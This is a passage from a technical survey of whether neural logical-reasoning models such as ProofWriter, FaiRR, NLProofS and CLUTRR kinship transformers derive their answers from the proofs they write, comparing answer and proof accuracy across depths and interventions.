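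Proofs fail at new depths much more often than answers do, which may be partly because of their length. A depth-5 proof has a longer chain than any the model wrote in training, whereas the answer is one word at every depth. The model might have worked out the conclusion and still be unable to write such a long derivation. A low proof score at an unfamiliar depth is therefore poor evidence that the model guessed the answer.

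In the closed world, moving from T5-large to T5-11B raises proof accuracy at depth 5 from 12.4% to 27.4% but lowers answer accuracy from 92.3% to 72.9%. The open-world scores change in the same directions, but by less. If the answer and proof both came from one internal derivation, the model that derives better should score higher on both. There is only one score for each size, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training. But T5-large answers most of these questions correctly despite its low proof accuracy, so answering them clearly doesn't require whatever ability it lacks in writing proofs.

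The same models also get more than 97% of the unprovable statements right, so their high answer scores don't come from treating every statement as provable. They can tell provable statements from unprovable ones at depths they never trained on, and could be doing this by deduction or by using a cue that usually accompanies it.

### "None" as a proof

The output format can explain why answer accuracy and proof accuracy are identical on statements that have no proof. In an open world, the proof "None" always goes with the answer Unknown. In a closed world, it goes with False for a positive statement such as "Dave is quiet", and with True for its negation, "Dave is not quiet".

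In either reading, the label and whether the question contains "not" together determine whether the proof should be "None". Because the model writes the label before the proof, it can get "None" right by following a simple convention, without consulting the rules again. The perfect agreement on these questions is therefore not evidence that the proof supported the answer. If either depends on the other, the proof probably depends on the answer.

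"None" also gives a reader nothing to check. To show that Dave isn't provably quiet, you would have to go through the rules that could make him quiet and show that each fails, but the model outputs only the result of such a search.

The overall averages make the mismatch look much smaller because they include unprovable statements. For the closed-world model trained to depth 3, the overall gap between answer and proof accuracy is 7.7 points. Among provable statements alone, it is about 13 points, and at depth 5 it is 45.5.

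The comparison with PRover may also favor ProofWriter. On the original data, PRover had to reproduce a failed branch of the search for every unprovable statement, while ProofWriter seems to have had to write only "None". ProofWriter's step-by-step version can write only "None" for such statements, and it still scores 97% on the proofs for Birds-Electricity, where they are common. Some of ProofWriter's 9-point lead in proof accuracy could therefore come from an easier target. Depth 5 offers a fairer comparison because almost all of its questions appear to be provable. There, both systems get 99.3% of the answers right, while proof accuracy is 86.4% for ProofWriter and 65.1% for PRover. The gap between answer and proof accuracy is therefore 12.9 points for ProofWriter and 34.2 for PRover, although in both systems the answer is independent of the displayed proof.

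### Asking the model about its own steps

Tafjord and colleagues recognized that All-At-Once might generate proof steps that it wouldn't label True if given each one separately. To test this, they turned each step into its own question. The theory contains only the facts and rule that the step uses, and the question is the step's conclusion. For the last step about Charlie, the model receives "Charlie is big", "Charlie is young" and R3, and is asked whether Charlie is quiet. If it outputs True for every step, the proof counts as verified.

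A proof that skips from "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is quiet" should fail this test, because the miniature theory would contain "big" and "kind" but not "young", so R3 wouldn't apply.

The table gives the share of questions with a correct proof, followed by the share with a proof that is both correct and verified.

| Depth | Trained to 5, closed | Trained to 5, open | Trained to 3, closed | Trained to 3, open |
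|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.8 / 95.8 | 96.9 / 96.8 | 93.4 / 93.2 | 94.5 / 94.3 |
| 4 | 93.1 / 92.9 | 94.8 / 94.6 | 69.9 / 66.7 | 71.4 / 66.1 |
| 5 | 89.3 / 89.3 | 91.4 / 90.8 | 27.4 / 13.8 | 35.1 / 16.4 |

Within the trained depths, nearly every correct proof passes verification. The models trained to depth 3 also verify more than 90% of their correct proofs at depth 4. At depth 5, the share drops to 50% in the closed world and 47% in the open world.

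When a correct proof fails, Tafjord and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the intermediate conclusions, because the model finds one-step questions very easy. The tree can cite the right sentences in the right arrangement while the text after it misstates what one of the rules yields. In the Charlie example, the model might write a perfect tree and then give c2 as "Charlie is kind" instead of "Charlie is young". If that is what happens at depth 5, the model often picks the right rules but can't write down what they establish, a mistake that a person who had worked through the derivation would rarely make.

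If a model passes the test, its proof agrees with its own judgments about single steps. This rules out one kind of empty proof, in which the model strings together labels that it would reject if asked. The test is therefore a useful check for someone who wants to rely on the conclusion.

A model's acceptance of each proof step when asked about it separately isn't evidence that the proof led to the answer, because the model processes these questions as new inputs after it has finished the original output. Suppose the model had wrongly labeled "Charlie is quiet" False, and someone then asked it about each of the three steps in the gold proof. The model would very likely accept all three, so the proof would pass even though it played no part in the model's answer.

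Tafjord and colleagues note that failing the check doesn't show that a proof is wrong either. The model may misjudge a valid step. In a closed world, the check is also incomplete. If a proof about Erin relies on "Erin is not kind", confirming that nothing makes her kind requires the full theory, so the check assumes that premise is true. "None" passes automatically because it has no steps. Tafjord and colleagues count only proofs that are both correct and verified, so their figures don't show how many non-matching proofs would pass.

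A more direct test of the connection between label and proof would force the model to begin with the wrong label and let it continue. If it then wrote "None" for a statement it can normally prove, the proof would depend on the label. If it wrote the usual proof, the proof would come mostly from the theory. Tafjord and colleagues didn't try this, and neither result could show that the proof caused the answer, because the model writes the answer first.

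### Circuits instead of deeper chains

Birds-Electricity changes the vocabulary and style of the theories instead of the depth, and here All-At-Once's answer and proof accuracy fall together. The model trained to depth 5 gets 85.5% of the answers and 84.5% of the proofs right. The two scores are identical on five of the six question sets and differ only on the largest set of circuit questions, at 83.3% for answers and 82.0% for proofs.

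If the proof score requires a right answer, only 1% of the Birds-Electricity questions have a right answer and a non-matching proof, and 6% of the proof failures come with a right answer. For the closed-world model at an unfamiliar depth, 63% of the proof failures do. As with PRover, the close match between answers and proofs on Birds-Electricity doesn't mean the answers come from the proofs. All-At-Once writes the answer first in both tests, so the difference must come from the questions.

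Two features of the circuit questions probably account for it. First, their proofs chain at most four rules, so a model trained to depth 5 has practice in writing proofs of that length. Second, most of the questions in the largest set have no proof. If the model labels one of these correctly, it only has to write "None" as the proof, and if it labels one incorrectly, it will usually invent a proof. When a proof does exist, a model that wrongly labels the statement unprovable will tend to write "None", so it again gets both the label and the proof wrong.

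## Kinship puzzles: the proof written before the answer

All-At-Once writes its answer before its proof, so the proof can't affect the answer. The obvious remedy is to have the model write the proof first. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained small transformers to do this on puzzles about family relations in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*. They also gave the trained models gold proofs in place of their own to see whether the answers would change.

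### Composing family relations

The puzzles come from CLUTRR, a benchmark that Sinha and colleagues released in 2019. Each puzzle is a short story about a family, followed by a question about how two of its members are related. One story has three sentences:

- Natasha is a granddaughter to Betty.
- Florence is Gregorio's sister.
- Gregorio is a brother of Natasha.

The question is how Florence is related to Betty. Gregorio is Natasha's brother, so he is Betty's grandson, and his sister Florence is therefore Betty's granddaughter. Unlike a RuleTaker theory, the story contains facts but no rules, so the model has to learn the rules of kinship, such as that a grandson's sister is a granddaughter, from its training examples.

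A puzzle's level is the number of relations its story states. A level-*k* story links *k* + 1 people, and answering the puzzle takes *k* − 1 steps. The Florence puzzle is at level 3, so it takes two steps.

The model answers with a whole sentence, which counts as right only if both the names and the relation are correct. There are 20 relations, so guesses are rarely right. A baseline that always picks the relation most common in training for the two names gets only about 7–11% right. A right answer with a bad proof is therefore much harder to attribute to guessing here than on True-or-False questions.

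### Four proof formats and a control

Every proof step combines two facts into a third. The proofs for the Florence puzzle draw on four steps:

- A: Gregorio is a brother of Natasha, and Natasha is a granddaughter of Betty, so Gregorio is a grandson of Betty.
- B: Florence is a sister of Gregorio, and Gregorio is a grandson of Betty, so Florence is a granddaughter of Betty.
- C: Florence is a sister of Gregorio, and Gregorio is a brother of Natasha, so Florence is a sister of Natasha.
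- D: Florence is a sister of Natasha, and Natasha is a granddaughter of Betty, so Florence is a granddaughter of Betty.

| Format | Steps, in the order written |
|---|---|
| Short forward | A, B |
| Short reversed | B, A |
| Long forward | A, C, D |
| Long reversed | D, C, A |

A forward proof starts from the story and ends with the answer. A reversed proof has the same steps in the opposite order, so it opens with the answer and then justifies it. Short proofs contain only the steps needed to reach the answer. Long proofs record a search in which a program combines known facts in pairs and writes down each new fact until it reaches the answer. In the long proofs above, step A is a dead end because steps C and D are enough to reach the answer.

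Gontier and colleagues trained a separate model on each format. They also trained a no-proof control, which writes "none" in place of the proof and then answers.

The main models have five layers and about 2.5 million parameters, or 3.5 million for a version of the data with stories written by crowdworkers. Each trained on 300,000 puzzles of levels 2, 4 and 6, so the short proofs in the training data had one, three or five steps. The test has 10,000 puzzles at each level from 2 to 10. Levels 3 and 5 test lengths between those in training, and levels 7 to 10 test longer ones.

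In early experiments, the models failed on facts they hadn't seen in training. Gontier and colleagues therefore replaced the 272 names in the data with 20 interchangeable ones, so that every possible fact appears in the training set. No complete test proof above level 2 appears there.

### What the checker accepts

A program scores the proofs for validity instead of comparing them with a gold proof. It turns each sentence back into two names and a relation, then checks that every step obeys the kinship rules and that its premises come from the story or another step. If it can't parse a sentence, the whole proof counts as invalid.

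As Gontier and colleagues describe it, the checker doesn't require the proof to reach the two people in the question. A proof with only step A would apparently pass, even though it doesn't mention Florence. The same mistake in the reversed format would leave only step B, which would fail because nothing supports its premise that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. Stopping too early can therefore hurt a model's validity score in the reversed format without affecting it in the forward one.

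### Scores by level

Each cell gives answer accuracy, then proof validity, in percent, for the templated stories. Exact values come from the labels on Gontier and colleagues' plots. Some of the highest points have no label, so a plus sign marks an approximate lower bound.

| Level | Short forward | Short reversed | Long forward | Long reversed | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 / 51.3 | 90+ / 1.4 | 85.6 / 65.0 | 86+ / 33.9 | 90+ |
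| 5 | 15.8 / 37.6 | 90+ / 20.5 | 87.7 / 74.7 | 86+ / 39.8 | 90+ |
| 6 (trained) | 81.6 / 76.9 | 90+ / 87.4 | 90.0 / 77.9 | 86+ / 66.5 | 90+ |
| 7 | 38.9 / 8.2 | 89.1 / 1.8 | 55.8 / 27.4 | 82.6 / 9.2 | 90+ |
| 8 | 9.1 / 15.5 | 54.3 / 2.0 | 25.3 / 13.3 | 39.0 / 6.6 | 75.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 / 13.4 | 20.5 / 1.5 | 14.5 / 5.8 | 17.1 / 3.3 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 / 7.1 | 7.2 / 0.7 | 8.5 / 2.7 | 4.8 / 2.1 | 20.4 |

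The no-proof model does best on long stories. At level 9 it gets 48.8% of the answers right, more than twice the score of any model that writes a proof. At level 10 the proof-writing models do no better than the baseline, while the no-proof model still gets a fifth of the answers right. Gontier and colleagues suspected that the proofs were often invalid and led the models to wrong answers.

Valid proofs are rare on stories longer than those in training, and no format exceeds 28% at level 7 or 16% at level 8. The forward formats produce valid proofs more often at levels 3 and 5, which fall between training lengths, but still less often than at level 6, where the proofs are longer. In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Reasoning with Transformer Language Models* (Angelard-Gontier, 2023), the lead author likens this decline to PRover's drop in performance at greater depths, a comparison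 that holds for PRover's proofs but not for its answers.

The short-reversed model shows the mismatch most clearly. Between levels 6 and 7, its proof validity falls from 87.4% to 1.8%, while its answer accuracy stays at around 90%. At least 87% of the level-7 puzzles therefore have a right answer with an invalid proof. Reversed proofs are valid less often than forward ones at every unseen length, but the answers given with them are right more often at nearly all of those lengths.

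Part of the difference in validity may come from the checker. If the models tend to stop at a familiar number of steps, the checker will pass many unfinished forward proofs and fail the reversed ones. The short-forward scores at level 3 fit this explanation. Validity is 51.3% and answer accuracy only 20.6%, so at least 30.7% of the puzzles have a valid proof and a wrong answer. Many of these proofs may correctly derive some other relation in the family.

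These results come from very small models and formulaic sentences. On the crowdworkers' stories, accuracy fell steadily as the level increased, and most proofs were invalid. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the no-proof result, though. A 145-million-parameter model trained on short reversed proofs generalized almost exactly like the small model trained on them, and no better than the small no-proof model.

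### Why reversed proofs come with right answers

Gontier and colleagues' explanation is that a reversed proof states the answer in its first step, which a model is more likely to get right than the last. Once the model has written "Florence is a granddaughter of Betty", it only has to repeat that sentence at the end, so the remaining steps can be wrong without making the answer wrong.

Training encourages this kind of copying. During training, the models learn to predict each next word of a complete example, so the proof before the answer is always the gold one, which contains the answer. The easiest way to predict the final sentence is to find it in the proof. The PRobr variant that learned to answer from gold proofs also did badly when its own proofs were wrong.

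Copying doesn't explain how the model gets the first step right. To write step B, it needs the premise that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, which appears in neither the story nor any earlier step. At level 7, that premise combines six of the story's seven relations. The model therefore has to work out nearly the whole chain internally before it writes anything, much as All-At-Once and the no-proof model do. A reversed proof appears before the final answer, but the model commits to that answer before writing most of the proof, so if the copying account is right, every step after the first is post hoc.

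The account is plausible, but Gontier and colleagues don't report how often the final answer repeats the first step, or how often that step is right when the rest of the proof is wrong. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer suggested the same thing about the first step and asked for an analysis. The reviewer also called the success of the no-proof model "really worrying" and asked whether any of the models were reasoning or had just learned where to look.

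### Gold proofs in place of the model's own

Gontier and colleagues tested whether the models rely on their proofs by giving them the story, the question and the gold proof, and having them write only the answer. The no-proof model again received "none" in place of the proof.

Gontier and colleagues report that every proof-trained model beat the no-proof model under this condition at levels 2 to 6. The short-forward model improved most. At level 3, its answer accuracy rose from 20.6% to around 90% or more. The story and question hadn't changed, so the model must have used the proof.

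The results at greater lengths are more mixed. Each cell below gives answer accuracy with the model's own proof, then with the gold proof.

| Level | Short forward | Short reversed | Long forward | Long reversed | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38.9 → 7.5 | 89.1 → 88.1 | 55.8 → 90+ | 82.6 → 90+ | 90+ |
| 8 | 9.1 → 0.0 | 54.3 → 42.7 | 25.3 → 59.9 | 39.0 → 86.7 | 75.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 → 0.0 | 20.5 → 18.6 | 14.5 → 29.0 | 17.1 → 52.2 | 48.8 |
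| 10 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 7.2 → 3.7 | 8.5 → 15.2 | 4.8 → 10.5 | 20.4 |

Gontier and colleagues write that gold proofs also help at these levels. The plotted values support this for the long formats, but the short-format models do worse with gold proofs than with the proofs they generate.

They attribute the failures at these levels to position. A forward proof states the answer in its last step, and in a longer proof that step comes at a position where the model never had to find the answer during training. Even at level 10, where every gold proof contains the answer, no model with a gold proof matches the one with no proof. Bad proofs therefore can't be the only reason the proof-writing models do worse.

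The short-forward model's score of zero suggests that it uses the proof, since swapping the proof should not have changed its score if it ignored the proof and answered from the story. It may be copying the wrong sentence, such as "Gregorio is a grandson of Betty", which is true but names the wrong person. A second test, which kept the original names and used mostly unseen facts, showed the same reversal. With gold proofs, the short-forward model's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 58.7% at level 6 but fell from 6.6% to 0.1% at level 7.

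So the models do use the proof, but this doesn't show that their own invalid proofs produced their right answers. At level 7, the long-reversed model gets 82.6% of the answers right but only 9.2% of the proofs valid, so at least 73% of the puzzles have a right answer with an invalid proof. With gold proofs, its accuracy rises to about 90% or more. That gain must come from puzzles the model previously got wrong, so it can't show why the model was already right on puzzles where its proof was invalid.

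Those answers could have come from a correct line in an otherwise broken proof, or directly from the story, as the no-proof model's answers must. In either case, a gold proof could still help the model on problems it would otherwise get wrong. At level 7, almost all of the short-reversed model's own proofs are invalid, yet replacing them with gold ones changes its accuracy by only one point. The model may be copying a first step that was usually right already, or it may not be using the proof at all, and the substitution can't distinguish between these explanations.

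### The warning about decoupled proofs

Gontier and colleagues concluded from the no-proof model's success that models may write their proofs "in a decoupled way from the computations yielding the final answer", which could give users a false sense of explainability.

The no-proof model alone is weak evidence for this because it is a separate network. It shows that answering these puzzles doesn't require a written proof, but a network trained to write proofs might still depend on them. The short-forward model clearly depends on its proofs, at least in part, since replacing them changes its answers drastically in both directions. The warning applies better to the reversed formats, where most of a proof can be wrong while the answer is right.

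A corrupted-proof condition would have tested this directly, as later corrupted-step experiments on modular arithmetic do. For example, one test could change the conclusion of the first step in the short reversed proof about Florence from "granddaughter" to "niece". A model that copies the first step will answer "niece", while one that works from the story will still answer "granddaughter". A second test could keep the original first step and change the second, so that it makes Gregorio Betty's nephew. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't using the second step.

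The most useful version of this experiment would edit the model's own invalid proofs in cases where its answer was right. If changing the first line changed the answer but changing the later lines didn't, that would confirm the copying account for the answers it is meant to explain. The edits should also keep the proof the same length. A gold proof at an unseen level differs from the model's own in both length and correctness, and either difference could change the answer.

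## Iterative ProofWriter and FaiRR: the answer derived from the proof

A kinship model that writes its proof first can still take the answer from the story, because the story stays in its input. Tafjord and colleagues prevented this in the other version of ProofWriter, which they call Iterative. Its neural network only derives conclusions from the theory, without receiving the question or outputting a label. A plain text search then looks for the question among those conclusions.

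### Deriving everything, then looking up the question

The network is another fine-tuned copy of T5-11B, and it has a single task. Given a theory, it outputs one conclusion that follows by one rule, along with the sentences that support it. The whole procedure is short:

1. Ask the network for one conclusion and its one-step proof.
2. Add the conclusion to the theory as a new sentence.
3. Repeat until the network outputs "None".
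4. Look for the question in the expanded theory. If it is there, the answer is True. If its negation is there, the answer is False.

If neither is there, the proof is "None" and the answer defaults to the matching label, such as Unknown in an open world.

The theory about Charlie needs three rounds. In an open world, a run without errors looks like this:

| Call | Added to the theory so far | Output |
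|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | "Charlie is kind", from R1 and F1 |
| 2 | "Charlie is kind" | "Charlie is young", from R2 and "Charlie is kind" |
| 3 | the above and "Charlie is young" | "Charlie is quiet", from R3, F2 and "Charlie is young" |
| 4 | the above and "Charlie is quiet" | "None" |

A program traces the citations back from "Charlie is quiet" and joins the three fragments into a proof. The same run also gives the answers False for "Charlie is not quiet" and Unknown for "Dave is quiet", so one run can answer every question about a theory.

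Tafjord and colleagues trained the network on single steps, with one training example for each of a theory's conclusions and a last example whose output is "None". A theory with three conclusions therefore gives four examples. The conclusions are in random order, except that each comes after any others that its gold proof relies on.

The iterative model builds a depth-5 proof from five steps of the kind it was trained on. Its training theories came from the sets with questions up to depth 3, yet at depth 5 in a closed world it gets 98.9% of the answers and 87.8% of the proofs right. All-At-Once, trained to the same depth, gets 72.9% and 27.4%.

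### Conclusions first, citations second

Tafjord and colleagues argue that these proofs are faithful "by definition", because a program builds them from inference steps that the model actually took. That is true of the conclusions. The network produced "Charlie is quiet" with "Charlie is young" in its input, and the answer is True only because the network produced "Charlie is quiet".

The citations in each step can't influence its conclusion, because T5 writes from left to right and the conclusion comes first. In one example from the paper's appendix, which has a theory of 27 sentences about animals, the output begins with "The cow is rough" and then cites the rule that whatever likes the bald eagle is rough and the fact that the cow likes the bald eagle. Each step is in this respect a small All-At-Once output.

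The citations don't influence later steps either, because step 2 adds only the conclusion to the theory. Replacing every citation with random sentence numbers would invalidate every proof but, with greedy decoding, change no answers. The faithful part of the proof is therefore the list of conclusions and their order. The arrows between them come from the citations the network generates, which may not identify the sentences it used.

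Sanyal and colleagues made the same objection about word order and also looked for cases where the report is wrong. They deleted the irrelevant sentences from theories on which a T5-large version of the iterative model had made errors, then put them back a few at a time. From "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model correctly derived "Chris is quiet". After they added "Steve is blue", it output "Dave is quiet", although the theory mentions no Dave. The added sentence had changed the conclusion, but the model still cited only the rule and the fact about Chris.

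These are a few hand-picked failures on theories with unfamiliar names, so they show that the citation can miss what drove a step, but not how often that happens. In another of their examples, the loop worked as intended, but one false conclusion seems to have led to another. The loop added the false conclusion "Dave is quiet" to a larger theory as a new sentence, and the model's next output was "Dave is not a cat", citing "Dave is quiet" and a rule that quiet people are cold.

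### When the search finds nothing

When a statement has no proof, its answer comes from the defaults, so it depends on everything the network derived and on when the network stopped. The network isn't given the question, so it can't have stopped because the question looked unprovable. In that sense the label Unknown comes from a failed search, which can't be said of All-At-Once.

But the displayed proof is still "None". A reader could ask for the list of derived conclusions instead, but would have to trust that it is complete, which it usually is. Tafjord and colleagues compared the list with the full set of true conclusions for theories from the depth-5 data, and it matched exactly for 93.9% of theories in the closed world and 94.8% in the open world. For a model that wrote the whole list in one pass, the figures were only 44.6% and 48.9%.

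For some statements, the original RuleTaker data asked for a failed branch of the search as the proof, instead of "None". A system can label these statements correctly without being able to produce that branch. Qu and colleagues tested EVR, an earlier system that works backwards through written sub-questions, on 8,577 such statements. It got 99.4% of the answers right but none of the proofs, because its method cannot write them.

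With negation as failure, the problem can also occur inside a proof. In a closed world, the network should also derive that Erin is big, and the proof of that step includes "Erin is not kind" as a premise with no proof of its own. If the theory also contained "Erin is blue", R1 would imply that she is kind, so R4 should no longer apply. But until the network has derived "Erin is kind", that sentence isn't in its input, and the network must work out internally that a proof of it exists to avoid the false step. If it gets this wrong, "Erin is big" stays in the theory even after "Erin is kind" is added, because the loop never removes sentences. A step that looks like one rule application can therefore require a whole internal search for a proof, which the guarantee about inference steps doesn't cover.

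### An 11-point gap with the answer read off the derivation

Iterative ProofWriter is a useful control because it takes its answers to provable questions from its derivations. Any gap between answer and proof accuracy on these questions must therefore have a cause other than the answer being computed separately. The gap is substantial. All figures are percentages.

| Depth | Closed world, answer / proof | Gap | Open world, answer / proof | Gap |
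|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.7 / 99.7 | 0 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 99.8 / 95.4 | 4.4 | 99.3 / 97.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 99.5 / 91.7 | 7.8 | 99.7 / 97.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 99.7 / 90.4 | 9.3 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 99.7 / 88.9 | 10.8 | 99.1 / 96.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 98.9 / 87.8 | 11.1 | 98.8 / 86.4 | 12.4 |

Luck can't explain the right answers, because if the network fails to derive a provable statement, the default answer is always wrong: False for a true positive statement, True for a false negated one, and Unknown for either in an open world. A right answer to a provable question therefore means that the network derived the right sentence. At depth 5 in the closed world, 11.1% of the questions have a right answer with a non-matching proof, and 91% of the non-matching proofs come with right answers. The second figure was 98% for PRover, whose answer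 can't depend on its proof. From the 91% and 98% alone, a reader would probably conclude that both systems write their proofs post hoc.

Tafjord and colleagues don't say what causes the gap, so what follows is inference from their other results and those of Sanyal and colleagues.

False or missing conclusions can explain only some of the non-matching proofs. The list of derived conclusions contains an error in 6.1% of the depth-5 theories, but 12.2% of the depth-5 questions have a non-matching proof. If the questions are spread fairly evenly over the theories, at least around half of these proofs come from theories where the network derived all the right conclusions and no others. The mismatch in those proofs must be in the links, which have no effect on the answer.

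The links may be wrong, or they may be acceptable but fail the exact-match test. The iterative model derives conclusions without using the question as a guide, so it can reach a conclusion by a long route when a short one exists. This may be why it matches only 95.4% of proofs at depth 1 in the closed world, compared with 99.6% for All-At-Once, which was trained on the shortest proofs. A valid longer proof should still count as a match, since Tafjord and colleagues say they enumerated all the proofs, but the extra steps create more chances to cite a wrong or unnecessary sentence.

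Sanyal and colleagues reran the T5-large version on theories from the shallower datasets, and at depth 3 it got 99.7% of the answers and 99.1% of the proofs right. For questions of the same depth on the depth-5 theories, Tafjord and colleagues had measured 98.4% for answers and 95.5% for proofs. The depth-5 theories have about twice as many conclusions, so there are more ways to prove each one. These results also suggest that the gap between answer and proof accuracy grows with the number of possible proofs as well as the length of the proof.

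Negation as failure probably adds to the gap in the closed world, where a proof may also have to cite unprovable statements. It can't explain why the gap in the open world jumps from 2.6 points at depth 4 to 12.4 at depth 5. T5-large shows nearly the same jump, from 4.1 to 14.2, which suggests that the depth-5 questions or their gold proofs are unusual in some way, but this is a guess.

### FaiRR: premises before the conclusion

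Sanyal and colleagues built FaiRR to reverse the order inside each step. It divides the work among three separately trained networks:

- The rule selector reads the question, the facts and the rules, and picks one rule or a signal to stop.
- The fact selector reads the question, the chosen rule and all the facts, including derived ones, and picks the facts that the rule needs.
- The composer reads only the chosen rule and facts, and writes the conclusion.

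The two selectors are RoBERTa-large classifiers, and the composer is a T5-large model. After the rule selector stops, a text search finds the answer, as in ProofWriter.

For the last step about Charlie, the rule selector should pick R3, and the fact selector should pick "Charlie is big" and "Charlie is young". The composer then receives only these three sentences, without the question, facts about other people or the other rules, so its conclusion can depend only on the sentences that the proof will cite. Replacing the citations with random ones would now change the conclusions and therefore the answers.

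That is a real gain over ProofWriter, but the composer can still draw a conclusion that its premises don't support. If the fact selector left out "Charlie is young", the design wouldn't prevent the composer from writing "Charlie is quiet". The composer's actual errors tend to be less serious. Given that Oliver is big and that big people are young, it wrote "the oliver is young", and in another case it shortened "the shoplifter" to "the shop".

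The selectors are also less restricted than the composer. The rule selector reads the whole theory and the question, so it could in principle work out the answer internally and then pick rules that lead to it. This matters most for unprovable statements. If the rule selector stops immediately, the answer is Unknown, and a single classifier with access to the full input has in effect chosen it, much as PRover's answer head would. Iterative ProofWriter answers Unknown only after deriving everything it can. FaiRR's guarantee is therefore weaker than Iterative ProofWriter's for statements it doesn't prove, although it is stronger for those it does.

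On the shallower open-world datasets, FaiRR gets 99.2% of the answers and 98.8% of the proofs right, slightly behind the iterative model's 99.8% and 99.7%. The next table gives results on deeper theories for models trained only up to depth 3. All three systems use T5-large, and each cell gives answer accuracy, then proof accuracy.

| Depth | All-At-Once | Iterative ProofWriter | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
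| No proof exists | 97.4 / 97.4 | 99.2 / 99.2 | 99.4 / 99.4 |
| 3 | 99.7 / 91.2 | 98.4 / 95.5 | 93.4 / 85.5 |
| 4 | 99.5 / 46.9 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 88.8 / 77.4 |
| 5 | 98.9 / 24.4 | 96.5 / 82.3 | 79.2 / 68.1 |
| All | 98.7 / 85.6 | 98.8 / 96.4 | 95.9 / 92.7 |

From depth 4 to depth 5, FaiRR's answer and proof accuracy both fall by about 9.5 points. Iterative ProofWriter's proof accuracy falls by 11.1 points but its answer accuracy falls by only 1, and the gap between the two drops is larger for All-At-Once ProofWriter. Sanyal and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that either version of ProofWriter gets its answers from its proofs.

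A gap between answer and proof scores does not show that a model's answers are independent of its proofs. All-At-Once does not derive its answers from its proofs, but this is already clear because it outputs the answer first. The iterative model does derive its answers from its proofs, and its scores diverge because citations can be wrong without affecting the answer. FaiRR's scores fall together mainly because its rule selector stops too early, which loses both the answer and the proof. PRover's scores also fell together on Birds-Electricity, even though its answers and proofs are not linked.

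FaiRR also has a gap, 11.1 points at depth 5, almost the same as the larger iterative model's in the closed world. FaiRR's composer sees only the cited sentences, so it can't cause the gap by using others. A likely cause is that the fact selector picks unneeded facts, which the composer then ignores, but Sanyal and colleagues don't break the mismatches down.

### Unfamiliar names

Sanyal and colleagues regard their robustness tests as their main results. They rewrote each depth-3 theory five times, changing the words but not the logic. In one test they replaced subjects (Charlie might become Paul or an alligator), in another they replaced attributes ("blue" might become "soft"), and in a third they replaced both. Consistency is the average share of rewritten theories on which a model's output matches its output on the original.

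| Replaced words | Iterative ProofWriter, answer / proof | Consistency | FaiRR, answer / proof | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 89.6 / 88.4 | 87.6 | 96.8 / 95.9 | 96.4 |
| Attributes | 97.8 / 97.4 | 97.4 | 96.7 / 95.6 | 96.5 |
| Both | 94.8 / 93.4 | 93.7 | 95.4 / 94.3 | 94.7 |

FaiRR's advantage over ProofWriter appears almost entirely when subjects are replaced. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that ProofWriter relies on spurious patterns involving names, which fits its tendency to generate the name Dave. However, ProofWriter is more accurate when both subjects and attributes are replaced than when only subjects are, which unfamiliar words alone don't explain.

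In the subject test, which uses new names, the iterative model's answer accuracy at depth 1 drops to 79.1% and its proof accuracy to 78.8%, so only about 1% of the non-matching proofs come with right answers. On the ordinary depth-5 questions, that share was 91% for T5-11B and 80% for T5-large. The answer is derived from the proof in both cases, but with new names the model gets the conclusions wrong, and therefore the answers, whereas on the ordinary questions it mostly gets the links in the proof wrong.

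### IBR: a stepwise proof beside a separate answer

A system can build a proof in steps without deriving its answer from that proof. IBR, by Qu and colleagues, uses a separate classifier to choose the answer before it starts the proof. At each step, it picks a sentence already in the proof and attaches a new fact or rule to it. For "Charlie is quiet", it would first attach R3, then attach F2 and R2 to R3, and continue until it picks a special node that ends the proof.

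One ablation of IBR also serves as an intervention. Giving IBR the correct sentence to attach at every step raised proof accuracy from 93.5% to 99.6%. Giving it only the correct place to attach the next sentence raised proof accuracy to 95.6%. Answer accuracy necessarily stayed at 99.4% in both cases.

IBR picks from existing sentences and writes no intermediate conclusions, so it is fast and cannot invent any. Qu and colleagues concede that it is less interpretable than systems that write them out.

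### NLProofS: checking steps that aim at the question

Both ProofWriter and FaiRR hide the question from the network that writes conclusions. This helps because, as Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) point out in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, a model given the statement it has to reach often generates an invalid step to get there. The drawback is that the model derives many valid but irrelevant conclusions when the question is hidden. That is tolerable in a theory with ten possible conclusions, but much less so in ordinary English, where a huge number of conclusions might follow from a few dozen sentences.

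Their system, NLProofS, shows the question to the network that writes the steps (a T5-large model) and adds a separate verifier to catch the invalid ones. The verifier is a RoBERTa model that sees only the premises and conclusion of one step, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1. It learned from gold steps and from spoiled copies of them, in which a premise was missing or swapped, or the conclusion negated. The score of a conclusion *u*, which follows from premises *v*₁ to *vₗ* by step *s*, is

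score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*vₗ*))

NLProofS generates many candidate steps and scores each by averaging the verifier's score with the confidence of the model that generated the step. Given sentences score 1, so a proof's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. NLProofS searches for the proof with the highest score.

To answer a RuleTaker question, the system tries to prove both the statement and its negation. A small classifier then takes the two proof scores and outputs True, False or Unknown. The answer therefore depends on the theory only through how sound the proofs appear. On the shallower open-world datasets, the system gets 99.3% of the answers and 99.2% of the proofs right.

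When Yang and colleagues removed the verifier's score, proof accuracy was still 91.4% but answer accuracy fell to 67.0%, the reverse of the usual mismatch. At least 24% of the questions therefore had a right proof and a wrong answer. They attribute this to training the step writer only on valid proofs. As a result, it gives high scores to its "proofs" of false statements as well as to its proofs of true ones, and the classifier can no longer use the two scores to tell them apart. Both attempts presumably use the same sentences, which would explain how the proof can match the correct one when the label is wrong.

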